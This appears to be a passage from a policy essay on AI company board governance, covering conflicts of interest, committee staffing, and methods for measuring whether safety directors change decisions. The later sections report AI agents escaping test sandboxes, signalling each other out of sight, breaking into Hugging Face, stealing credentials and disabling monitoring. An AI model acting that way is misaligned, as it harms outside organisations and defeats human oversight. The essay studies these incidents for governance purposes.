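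AI developers couldn't share directors freely, because US antitrust law generally bars the same person from serving on the boards of two competing corporations. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 as the two companies began to compete in phones and regulators examined the overlap. A researcher who joined OpenAI Group's board couldn't also serve on Anthropic's or Meta's.

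A shortage of qualified directors in AI would more likely lead to long vacancies, weak second choices and directors with too many other duties. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, for example, already combine their seats on the OpenAI Foundation's board with other demanding jobs.

Developers can reduce the competition for candidates by considering people who are less well known. The deputy head of an evaluation team may know more about recent tests than its founder, and is less likely to be excluded by a rule aimed at people who run organisations. The second of the two seats in the proposed target can go to someone who passes only the broad test, such as a former head of clinical trials, and far more candidates fall into that group.

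### Christiano's two jobs

In his government job, Christiano is recused from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, according to a footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement. Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest.

He probably had little choice about the first part, since a federal criminal law bars officials from taking part in particular government matters that affect the finances of an organisation on whose board they sit. The second part is a sensible addition, because a harsh government evaluation of an Anthropic model could help OpenAI even without mentioning it.

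The footnote still leaves some cases unclear. Suppose Christiano's government centre drafts guidance on how developers should contain AI agents during tests. The guidance would not evaluate a model or name OpenAI, but OpenAI would have to decide whether to follow it. Christiano should probably stay out of that work too.

The footnote also covers only his government job. If the centre criticised an OpenAI model and the Safety and Security Committee met to discuss its reply, he would be judging his colleagues' work. He may also know confidential facts about rivals' models from his years of testing them, and he would still know those facts if he recused himself.

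It would be cleaner for Christiano to leave one of his two jobs. But so few people have his experience that holding both is defensible for a while, provided his employers publish the terms of the arrangement in more detail than a footnote. They should also name someone other than him to rule on doubtful cases.

### Shares and exit agreements

The announcement left open whether Christiano owned OpenAI equity. In the comments on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), as posted on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he owned none and had owned none when he joined the government. This is his own account, but it is specific, and OpenAI could easily contradict it if it were false.

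The same discussion raised a problem that an ordinary check for shares would miss. According to a summary cited by a commenter, OpenAI's standard exit agreement barred former staff from criticising the company, required them to keep the agreement secret and forbade them to interfere with the company's relationships with staff and investors. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the agreement when he left in 2021, but disputed the summary's legal and practical analysis. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was releasing former employees from the ban on criticism, unless the promise was mutual.

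Some commenters thought Christiano's history with the company disqualified him. One wrote that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the commenter, "to behave in low-integrity ways". Another trusted him to resign and explain why if the role proved useless. Both comments are opinions about his character, which no form can settle, but a company can at least remove doubt about whether a director is legally free to speak. Before a former employee joins its board, it should publish any exit agreement that still binds them and waive every term that could stop them from criticising the company or reporting a danger.

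### From Anthropic's Trust to its payroll

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that existing trustees consult the company when choosing new ones. Cuéllar planned to return to Stanford University that summer to run two of its programmes.

In August he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations. Anthropic's announcement said he had stepped down from the Trust to join the company. It did not mention a waiting period or say when he and the company had begun discussing the job.

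That date matters because the Trust chooses most of the directors who oversee Anthropic's managers. A trustee who hopes those managers will hire him has a reason to choose directors they like. Two of the Trust's choices, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, joined the board while Cuéllar was a trustee. Nothing public suggests that he was discussing a job at the time or that the prospect of one affected his judgement, but outsiders cannot rule out either.

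There is an innocent explanation. Cuéllar was an obvious candidate for the post because he had co-led California's working group on frontier AI and served in three presidential administrations. A company that works closely with able trustees will sometimes want to employ one.

A cooling-off period is a fixed wait between two jobs that could conflict. American law already bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on the company's audit at that firm within the previous year. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors also cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts.

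Anthropic could apply a one-year wait to trustees and outside directors. Under that rule, Cuéllar could not have started until August 2027. A year is long enough to make a job offer a weak reward for a friendly vote, though it might discourage mid-career people from becoming trustees. The Trust should also require any member who begins job talks to tell the chair that day and stop voting. This second rule would impose almost no burden and covers the most dangerous period, when the trustee wants the job but still has a vote.

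### Paying directors without shares

Directors of large American companies earn a little over $300,000 a year on average, more than half of it in shares. Shares are a bad form of pay for a director who may have to delay a product. If a safety-qualified director receives $200,000 in shares every year for four years and the price stays flat, she will hold $800,000 of stock. If news of a delay would then cut the price by 10%, her vote to delay would cost her $80,000.

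The draft independence clause allows standard share grants for board service, but cash would be better for this seat. Anthropic's trustees are well paid but own none of the company, and Ben Bernanke still agreed to join them. Some good candidates will refuse because a developer would pay them far more as an employee, though that may be a useful filter.

Cash can also make a director cautious if she needs the income and fears losing the seat. A fixed term of three or four years would help, if the company must pay her remaining fees when it removes her for anything other than serious misconduct. She will also want the company to cover her legal costs if shareholders sue, as companies usually do for their directors.

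### More than a day a week

Surveys of American directors suggest that an ordinary board seat takes around 250 hours a year. The job of a safety specialist at a frontier developer could easily take twice as long. A rough estimate, in which all the figures are assumptions, would be:

- Eight major model releases, with four days on each: 32 days
- Six committee meetings, with two days for each including preparation: 12 days
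- One day a month with the safety staff: 12 days
- Serious incidents: 10 days

That makes 66 days, or about 530 hours. After the financial crisis, a British government review led by the banker David Walker recommended that outside directors of a major bank commit at least 30 to 36 days a year. It also said banks should give them dedicated support, separate from the normal board papers.

Even 66 days may be too few in a bad year. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing. A director who spent three hours on each would need more than 240 hours, nearly as much time as an ordinary director gives to the whole job. She needs someone to read the reports first, and that person should not work for the managers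 whose decisions the reports describe.

### Who works for the Safety and Security Committee?

In a November 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer pointed out that the committee consisted of four part-time volunteers with other jobs. He said it would be "a big failure mode" if they had to do all the work themselves. Ten months later, his group, Not For Private Gain, still found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. By then the Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but had not appointed a chief executive.

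The OpenAI Foundation advertised more than 20 roles in *Come build the OpenAI Foundation*. Those it named included a head of grant operations, a head of talent and a leader for research on Alzheimer's disease. None of the named roles was for the Safety and Security Committee, but the Foundation did not name every role.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the finding publicly. The closest thing to a reply came earlier, at the Musk trial in May 2026. A lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers. Taylor testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Keeping the research in the company is fair, but the nonprofit's committee can stop a release, so it needs people who can judge the quality of that research.

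The restructuring agreements require the company to supply the nonprofit with staff and resources free of charge, under a support agreement that OpenAI has not published. Company employees may therefore already be working for the committee without outsiders knowing. They would still depend on the company for promotion, so the committee should be able to hire and dismiss at least some of its own staff.

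A small team would be enough, such as two people who have tested models, a security specialist, a lawyer and someone to track incidents. If each of the five cost $600,000 a year, the team would cost $3 million, or 0.3% of the $1 billion that the Foundation has said it will invest over a year.

The committee also needs its own outside lawyers. California's suit names both the Foundation and the company as defendants, and their interests may differ. If managers kept incidents from the committee, the Foundation might want to say so in court, but a lawyer who also represented the company could not easily advise it to do that. Audit committees at listed companies already have a legal right to hire their own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has separate counsel.

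### What directors should be able to see

Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents in California's complaint. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, company spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand misbehaving models and that every major developer faced the problem. The public does not know how many of the incidents reached the committee.

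Kolter's formal rights to information may not have helped him, because they cover only what the company's directors receive. If managers don't tell the directors about an incident, he doesn't hear about it either.

OpenAI is about to give outsiders better access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the embedded assessors will be able to see versions of models saved at different stages of training, source code, test data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Each group gets only what its project requires. A director who votes on releases should be able to see at least as much, through her staff if she lacks the time. She should also receive the assessors' reports directly, before managers summarise them.

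The July attack on Hugging Face shows why directors need more than summaries. OpenAI had emphasised the importance of monitoring the AI systems it used internally. It later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A director who read only that the company monitored its agents would have had no reason to worry. With access to the monitoring system, her staff could have listed the tests it did not cover.

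Directors need direct contact with employees as much as they need documents. The Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer of a large bank to report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. A frontier developer's head of safety could report to both in the same way. The committee should speak with that person alone at every meeting, and any decision to dismiss them should need its approval. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. Under this arrangement, a committee could at least have asked him why he was leaving.

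Silicon Valley Bank shows the limits of such rules, because frequent meetings are of little use if nobody present is responsible for reporting problems. The bank's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, but the bank had no chief risk officer for much of that year.

### A full-time trustee at Anthropic

A critic of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has suggested that at least one trustee, ideally someone with safety expertise, should work full time and spend much of that time talking to employees and outside experts. The critic also wanted the Trust to employ an alignment researcher who would work inside Anthropic but whom Anthropic could not fire.

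A defender of the Trust replied that it is a backstop meant to keep the company to its mission, not to manage daily business. He said trustees already receive reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. This reasonably describes the trustees' job, but someone has to understand those reports, and the Trust has no AI safety specialist.

A full-time trustee would have more chances to become friendly with managers, and would depend on the post for a living. A single fixed term, followed by the one-year ban on working for Anthropic, would reduce both risks. The Trust could try having a full-time trustee without removing anyone, by giving Cuéllar's old seat to a safety researcher willing to leave their current job.

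## Testing whether pressure changed who sits on the boards

Suppose campaigners write to Anthropic's trustees in January, and in March the Trust appoints a safety researcher to a vacant board seat. The trustees may have chosen her before they received the letter. Finding out whether the letter worked requires counting the right things and estimating what the count would have been without it.

### What to count, and how companies can inflate it

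Five measures cover most of the changes a campaign would want, but a company can raise its score on each without improving its board.

| Measure | What to record | Way to inflate it | Rule that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified seats | Directors who pass the strict and broad tests | Rewrite a director's biography | Require evidence from outside the company |
| Voting rights | Qualified directors with a vote, for each board | Make a specialist a board observer | Count observers separately |
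| Committee places | Qualified members of the committee that can stop a release | Put the specialist on a committee that only advises | Record each committee's written powers |
| Time to fill a vacancy | Days from a departure to the successor's first day | Abolish the seat or appoint a stopgap | Keep the clock running in both cases |
| Length of service | Months that each qualified director serves | Keep a director who has stopped attending | Record attendance |

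Attendance is easiest to check at listed American companies, which must name any director who attended fewer than three-quarters of the meetings.

OpenAI's recent appointments show that a count can be wrong even if nobody is trying to game it. Axios reported that Paul Christiano was on both of OpenAI's boards, but he is only an observer on OpenAI Group's. A coder (someone who classifies directors under written rules) who relied on that report would have raised OpenAI Group's strict count from zero to one. Coders should therefore prefer a company's filings and formal announcements to press reports when they record who has a vote.

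For expertise, they should instead distrust the company's description. When Paul Nakasone joined the board, OpenAI (2024) said the appointment reflected its "commitment to safety and security". Two months later, it introduced Zico Kolter as a source of "expertise in AI safety and alignment". A coder who searched the two announcements for the word "safety" would classify both men the same way, although only Kolter passes the strict test.

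Enlarging a board can also distort the figures. In July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince joined OpenAI Group's board, which grew from seven voting directors to nine. The share of directors who met the broad test fell from 29% to 22%, although no qualified director had left.

An annual count can also reward a last-minute appointment. On 31 October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had two directors who met the strict test for expertise. But Christiano had served for only about 1.7 of the previous 12 months, so the average over the year was

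(12 + 1.7) ÷ 12 ≈ 1.1

Publishing this average next to the year-end count would give companies less reason to appoint someone in the last week of December.

### Compared with what?

The simplest test is to compare a board before and after the pressure, but this can't separate the effect of the pressure from the effects of other events at the time. The Foundation's strict count rose from one in June 2026 to two in September, so anyone who wrote to OpenAI that summer could claim a success, even if something else caused the increase. Before-and-after comparisons of Britain's targets for women directors have the same problem.

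A comparison group helps. Suppose campaigners press ten companies and leave ten others alone. The pressed companies go from an average of 0.4 qualified directors to 1.2, while the others go from 0.3 to 0.7. The pressed companies gained 0.8, but the others gained 0.4 without any pressure, so the estimated effect is

(1.2 − 0.4) − (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.4

This method is called difference-in-differences. The two groups can start at different levels, but researchers assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the campaign. This is the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the campaign, so they check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The assumption fails if campaigners picked the companies that were about to change anyway.

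### The index funds' campaign for women directors

One of the best studies of this kind concerns the "Big Three" fund managers, State Street, BlackRock and Vanguard. Their funds mostly track share indexes and own part of nearly every large American company. In March 2017, State Street put a statue of a girl in front of Wall Street's bronze bull and threatened to vote against the chairs of nominating committees at companies with no women directors. It opposed nearly 70% of those chairs in 2017, up from about 20% in earlier years. BlackRock and Vanguard announced similar campaigns over the following year.

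Gormley, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *The Big Three and Board Gender Diversity*, examined American boards from 2014 to 2019. Because the campaigns were aimed at the whole market, there was no untouched comparison group, so they compared companies by how much of their stock the three managers held in December 2016, just before the campaigns began. A manager with more stock has more votes, so companies have more reason to take its threats seriously. Holdings depend largely on which indexes include a company, and index membership has no obvious connection to a company's plans for recruiting women.

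These holdings typically varied between companies by 8.6 percentage points (one standard deviation). During the campaigns, a company with holdings that much higher gained about 0.10 more women on its board a year, after subtracting those who left. The difference is large, since the average company in the study gained only 0.13 a year. By 2019, women's share of board seats had risen by 2.4 percentage points more at the company with higher holdings.

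A rough calculation converts this into an effect on the whole market. The Big Three held 13% of the average company, and women's share of all seats rose by 6.6 points between 2016 and 2019. If companies with no Big Three holdings felt no pressure, the campaigns account for about

(13 ÷ 8.6) × 2.4 ≈ 3.6 points

or 55% of the rise. Gormley and colleagues put the share at a minimum of one-third to two-thirds, depending on the estimate.

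The evidence for parallel trends is good. In 2015 and 2016, the size of the Big Three's holdings made almost no difference to how many women a company added. The timing of the effect also matched when each manager began applying pressure. State Street's holdings predicted more women directors in 2017, while BlackRock started later and its holdings did so only from 2018. A general change in attitudes would not explain that order. Women's share of new directors began to rise in April 2017, a month after State Street's announcement and before the #MeToo movement spread in October.

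Where the Big Three held more stock, women directors also became more likely to chair committees, and newly appointed women were less likely to have an existing connection to the chief executive. For any safety specialist who joins a board, an AI campaign could record whether they chair a committee and whether they already had a connection to the chief executive.

Gormley and colleagues found an effect about half as large, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, at companies with two classes of shares, the arrangement that gives founders control at Meta and Alphabet. Only 6.7% of the companies in the study had two classes, so the result is uncertain, but it fits the expectation that investors achieve less when they can't outvote a founder.

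The method also cannot detect a change that affects every company equally. Other investors and proxy advisers took up the Big Three's demand, which probably helped women win seats at companies where the three held little stock. Gormley and colleagues therefore regard their estimate as a minimum. The estimate could instead be too high if heavily pressed companies had recruited women whom other companies would have appointed. But women directors did not become busier or better paid after 2016, so competition for them was probably mild, whereas competition for AI safety specialists would be much stronger.

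### Why eight companies are too few

Gormley and colleagues could compare many companies, whereas a campaign aimed at frontier developers has perhaps eight to compare. Suppose campaigners press four of them and, two years later, three of those four have appointed a safety-qualified director and none of the others has.

That looks convincing, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of such a lopsided result if pressure made no difference. There are 56 ways to choose three companies out of eight. In four of them, all three companies belong to the pressed group, so the probability is

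4 ÷ 56 ≈ 0.071

Researchers usually look for a probability below 0.05. If all four pressed companies made an appointment and none of the others did, the probability would be 1 ÷ 70, or 0.014. These figures are one-sided, counting only results that favour the campaign. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction would double them.

Four against none is also the only result that passes. If a single unpressed company makes an appointment as well, the figure goes back up to 0.071. Now suppose that pressure is very effective and raises a company's chance of making an appointment from 10% to 60%. The probability of a perfect score is still only

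0.6⁴ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.085

So the campaign would fail the test about 11 times out of 12.

Even if every company that campaigners approached appointed a safety expert, the pressure might not have been the cause. Campaigners sensibly start with the company most likely to agree, which is why Anthropic's vacant board seat is such a good opening. But a company with an empty seat was going to appoint somebody anyway, so an appointment there is weak evidence that pressure worked. Campaigners could make the test fair by choosing at random which company to approach first, but few would agree to ignore a vacancy for a year because of a random draw.

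The companies also watch one another. If pressure led OpenAI to give a safety specialist a vote on its company board, Anthropic's trustees might feel they had to match it, even if no campaigner had contacted them. The comparison group would then have changed because of the campaign, and the estimated effect would be too small. A shortage of candidates could make the estimate too large. If a pressed company recruited the one researcher whom an unpressed rival was about to appoint, the gap between the groups would grow even though the industry had gained no qualified directors. A few such cases would hardly matter among thousands of companies, but among eight they could produce the entire result.

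### Why did OpenAI choose Christiano?

When there are too few cases for statistics, investigators can study one case closely using a method called process tracing. They list the possible causes, work out what traces each should have left, and look for traces that only one of them was likely to leave.

When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it connected the appointment to its commitments to the Attorneys General. This is only weak evidence that the deadline caused it, because thanking two regulators is polite whatever the reason for appointing someone. Suppose the Foundation had a 90% chance of including those words if the deadline was decisive, and a 70% chance if it was not. Reading them should then multiply the odds that the deadline was decisive by only 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3.

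We need to explain why someone joined only the Foundation's board in September 2026, and why that person was an alignment researcher.

The deadline of 28 October 2026 for a second Foundation-only director explains why OpenAI filled the seat, but not why it chose a specialist. OpenAI had originally planned to move a sitting director. According to the page on its structure, still online in June, a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there and become a non-voting observer at the company. Christiano's observer role was therefore planned before he was chosen. At some point, OpenAI dropped this plan and decided to bring in someone new.

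OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it announced Christiano's appointment 50 days later. Adding an expert to the committee responsible for safety would have been a natural response, but 50 days is fast for a new search, since companies often spend several months vetting finalists. The incident could more easily have changed OpenAI's choice among people it was already considering. Gormley and colleagues suggest that some companies responded quickly to State Street by changing their choice among existing candidates.

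In his statement on joining the board, Christiano cited "recent incidents" as evidence that AI agents might really try to undermine human control. That helps explain why he accepted, but not why OpenAI asked him. The OpenAI Foundation did not mention the attack when it announced his appointment.

**Public criticism.** In November 2025, Not For Private Gain published five indicators for judging the restructured OpenAI, including the appointment of a new, independent Foundation director with expertise relevant to safety and security decisions. That month, 80,000 Hours summarised the lawyer Tyler Whitmer as asking whether OpenAI would choose a true AI safety expert or a "shill". Christiano fits the critics' request much better than he fits anything in the restructuring agreements, which required no expertise. The critics published their test ten months beforehand, so they could not have adjusted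 it to suit the result.

If OpenAI had been trying to satisfy these critics, though, it would probably have acted on their other requests too. They had asked for a chief executive for the Foundation, staff for the Safety and Security Committee, and publication of the documents that define the committee's powers. By early September, Not For Private Gain had seen none of these, although releasing a document is easier than giving a board seat to someone who thinks the industry is on a dangerous course. The group's September report repeated the request for a second Foundation-only director, but it was published too soon before the announcement to have prompted the search.

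**OpenAI's own wishes.** OpenAI appointed Kolter in August 2024, more than a year before it signed the restructuring agreements, so it has chosen a safety researcher without a legal deadline. It was still under pressure then, because the leaders of its main team on long-term AI risk had resigned three months earlier. It also knew Christiano well because he had led its alignment research for years. But the next three directors it added were Adebayo Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince, who all came from finance and received votes on both boards. If OpenAI's directors had long wanted another safety researcher, they passed up several chances to appoint one.

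The deadline very probably created the opening. The attack on Hugging Face is the best single explanation for why a specialist filled it, though public evidence is limited and some directors may already have favoured a specialist. Criticism could have contributed by making a weak appointment embarrassing. Because these causes can work together, dividing the credit into percentages would be a mistake.

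Better evidence exists, but it is private.

| Missing evidence | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| The date when OpenAI first approached Christiano | A date before July would rule out the attack as the reason for asking him |
| The list of skills that OpenAI wanted in the new director, with dates | Whether it was looking for a safety specialist before the attack |
| Board minutes on dropping the plan to move a sitting director | When the plan changed, and the reasons directors gave |
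| The names of other candidates | A list of financiers would suggest that OpenAI mainly wanted to meet the deadline |
| Letters between OpenAI and the Attorneys General | Whether the states privately asked for a specialist |

Christiano or OpenAI could easily supply the date. The minutes may become public through California's lawsuit over the attack, since the Musk trial revealed a good deal of the board's private business.

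### A measurement plan fixed in advance

Campaigners can avoid some of this guesswork by deciding how they will judge the next appointment before it happens. A plan for the eight developers might have these terms:

- **Baseline.** The coders record every board as it stands on 31 December 2026. They also reconstruct the boards at the end of the three previous years, to show any trend that was already under way. If a company such as DeepSeek does not publish its directors, they write "unknown" instead of zero.
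- **Coding rules.** The coders apply the strict and broad tests and record the five measures above. A director counts from the first day she can vote. Each decision cites a document, which the coders save in case the company later changes its website.
- **Two independent coders.** Neither works for the campaign or a developer. They classify the directors separately, from biographies without company names where that is practical, and publish their Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance. If it is below 0.6, they clarify the rules and start again before anyone adds up the totals. A third person settles the remaining disputes.
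- **A log of the pressure.** The campaigners record the date of every letter, meeting and shareholder proposal. Before approaching a company, they also write down how likely they think it is to appoint a specialist within a year if they do nothing.
- **Failure.** The campaign has failed if, by the end of 2027, fewer than two of the four pressed companies have gained an independent voting director who meets the strict test. A director who leaves within six months does not count.

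A campaign should record its baseline before 2027, because the companies that signed the White House Accord aim to have their independent board committees meet by 31 January. A campaign that started counting in February would miss any specialists the companies appointed for those meetings.

The forecasts in the log remind campaigners what they expected. If campaigners gave Anthropic a 70% chance of appointing a specialist without their help, they cannot later present the appointment as a major success for their campaign.

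Two appointments would meet the campaign's numerical goal but would not show that the campaign influenced them, because both companies might have chosen their directors before the first letter arrived. For each appointment, the campaigners should ask the company when its search began and what changed its requirements. They should claim influence only if dated documents or someone involved in the choice supports the claim. If directors refuse to answer, the campaigners should report the appointment and describe its cause as unknown.

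A donor could enforce the plan by withholding part of the campaign's grant until the coders publish their results. The money should depend on publication, not on success, because campaigners who would lose funding over a low count would be tempted to argue with the coders.

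## Testing whether the directors change safety decisions

Even if the campaign succeeds and two developers give safety researchers a vote on their boards by the end of 2027, those directors could attend every meeting for three years without changing any release. A director reduces harm only if she learns about a danger, the board acts differently because of her, and the action works.

| What to find out | Signs to look for | How the signs can mislead |
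|---|---|---|
| Does the director get the information? | Incidents reach the committee within days, test results arrive before managers fix a release date, and staff talk to her alone | A 300-page report can bury the one fact that matters |
| Does the board decide differently? | Delayed releases, conditions on a release, changes to the safety budget, dissent in the minutes | Managers may have planned the delay anyway |
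| Does harm fall? | Fewer and milder incidents for the same amount of testing, and faster detection | Better monitoring finds more incidents, so the count may rise at first |

Harm is the hardest of these to measure, because the worst accidents are rare. Imagine a developer that has a serious accident once every two years on average, and a director who would halve that rate. If accidents happen independently of one another, the chance of three years without one is

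e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 if she makes no difference

e^(−0.75) ≈ 0.47 if she halves the rate

An accident-free record is only about twice as likely with an effective director as with an ineffective one, so it should not persuade a sceptic that the director makes a difference. Safety decisions happen far more often than accidents and leave better evidence.

### Two formal delays at OpenAI

In November 2025, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, saying that its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he had to answer under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He testified that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for information or data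 before its final review had also ended up delaying a model. He said that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that a safety committee has changed what a frontier developer did. The unplanned delays are also encouraging, because they suggest someone read the papers closely enough to notice what was missing. Kolter had some reason to present his committee as effective, but he was testifying under oath and colleagues could contradict his account.

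His answer leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what OpenAI changed during the delays. The committee became an independent oversight body under Kolter in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), so his testimony covers about 20 months. The significance of two formal requests in that time depends on how many models the committee reviewed, such as ten or 40. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asks only for delays they can easily accept.

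A committee can also have influence without causing a delay. If engineers expect Kolter to object to a weak safeguard, they may fix it before he sees the model. Only the engineers could confirm that, so anyone studying the committee would need to interview them.

OpenAI's own procedure allows a clearer test. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the board's committee oversees those decisions. If the advisory group wanted ten weeks of extra testing, the leaders allowed two, and the committee restored the other eight, that would be clear evidence of the committee's influence. OpenAI could publish how many such disagreements occurred each year, and how they ended, without revealing anything about its models.

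The framework is a less encouraging sign. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but by September 2026 had not updated it for 17 months, according to Not For Private Gain. It still described the company's structure before the restructuring and did not specify safeguards for models at the highest danger level, which OpenAI calls Critical. An active safety committee should have insisted on those safeguards before a model reached that level. It may have done so, but there is no public record of it.

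### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 followed two months of warning signs. In May, agents in training found a way to reach the internet from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. They also began leaving one another messages on an improvised board. According to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, a team at the company noticed the messages that month but did not understand their significance.

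On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board as a side effect, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents soon found another way to communicate. Then, over a weekend, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, running code on its servers, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

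An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". It is still not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the messages in May, the suspicious activity that staff noticed in June or the crash in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The state has not yet proved this, and missing the signs would be a very different failure from ignoring them.

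Either nobody told the committee, or its members knew and made a bad decision by letting the tests resume. The first seems more likely for May, because a team that did not understand the messages had little reason to alert the board. It is less obvious for July, when the agents had brought down a server.

Either way, the attack happened while Kolter, who passes the strict test for expertise, was chairing the committee. He may still have been effective, since he may have prevented other accidents that nobody will hear about. But the attack does show that one expert with power over releases is not enough. The two delays he described under oath concerned releases, while the agents did their damage during training and testing, when there was no release to delay. The committee's remit also covers development, so it could have asked for tighter controls on tests. Judging the committee only by delayed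 releases overlooks this part of its work.

An expert who had designed tests like those might well have asked what an agent does when it cannot finish the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the topics that help to explain the incident. The expert might also have asked whether the company's monitors run during tests; in this case they did not.

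OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. No board could react that quickly, because directors meet every few weeks at most.

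OpenAI ran the replay itself, on a system it had built after learning what to look for, so the result probably makes the system look better than it is. In its lawsuit, California says OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A director with technical experience would be well placed to keep asking whether the monitors still work.

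### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI has since made two big release decisions. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. It released the model that month anyway, as GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September, it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

It is not clear what the committee required before the first release. In a letter published on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal asked why OpenAI, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, had deployed a model that it acknowledged would be harder to monitor (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked about the committee.

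OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra looks like what a safety-minded board would want. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The decision was also expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, pointed out that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

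Paul Christiano had joined the committee 19 days earlier, but neither account gives the committee a role, and Jackson describes the decision as seemingly OpenAI's own. If the safety staff recommended holding the model back and the chief executive agreed, the process worked without the directors. The directors would deserve credit only if managers had wanted to release the model, or if staff had set a stricter standard because they expected the committee to enforce it.

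OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got past its network controls on 20 September, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. The public does not know whether the committee asked for the halt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company's safety determinations "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. This wording does not indicate how many of those decisions the committee sees.

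Even less is known about Anthropic. No decision by its safety and risk committee appears to be public, although the company had reason to convene it. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Both companies' models broke into other organisations' systems, although OpenAI's committee had an AI safety expert that summer and Anthropic's had none. This comparison does not show whether the expert made a difference, because the models, the tests and the effort each company put into finding incidents all differed.

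### When outside directors help

Other industries have enough companies for statistical comparisons. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied what happened when American companies had to add outsiders to their boards. After Enron, new rules required listed companies to fill their audit committees entirely with independent directors. Companies that already did so had little to change, while the others had to recruit. Comparing the two groups is informative because the rules forced the change, so the companies that added outsiders weren't just the better-run ones that chose to.

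The researchers also estimated how hard it was for an outsider to learn about each company. They counted a company as easy to learn about if many stock analysts followed it and their profit forecasts were accurate and close together. Adding outside directors improved performance at companies that were easy to learn about and worsened it at those that were hard to learn about, so an average across all the companies would have hidden both effects.

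On safety, a frontier developer is among the companies that outside directors find hardest to learn about. Analysts now follow Anthropic, but they forecast its earnings, not whether its next model can hide its intentions. The comparison is imperfect because the study measured financial performance and most of the new directors were not specialists. An expert needs less time and help to understand a technical report, so she can make the information easier for the whole board to use, but only if she receives the report.

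OpenAI's directors already doubted in 2023 that managers were keeping them informed. Getting information may have become harder again in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other bodies, that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

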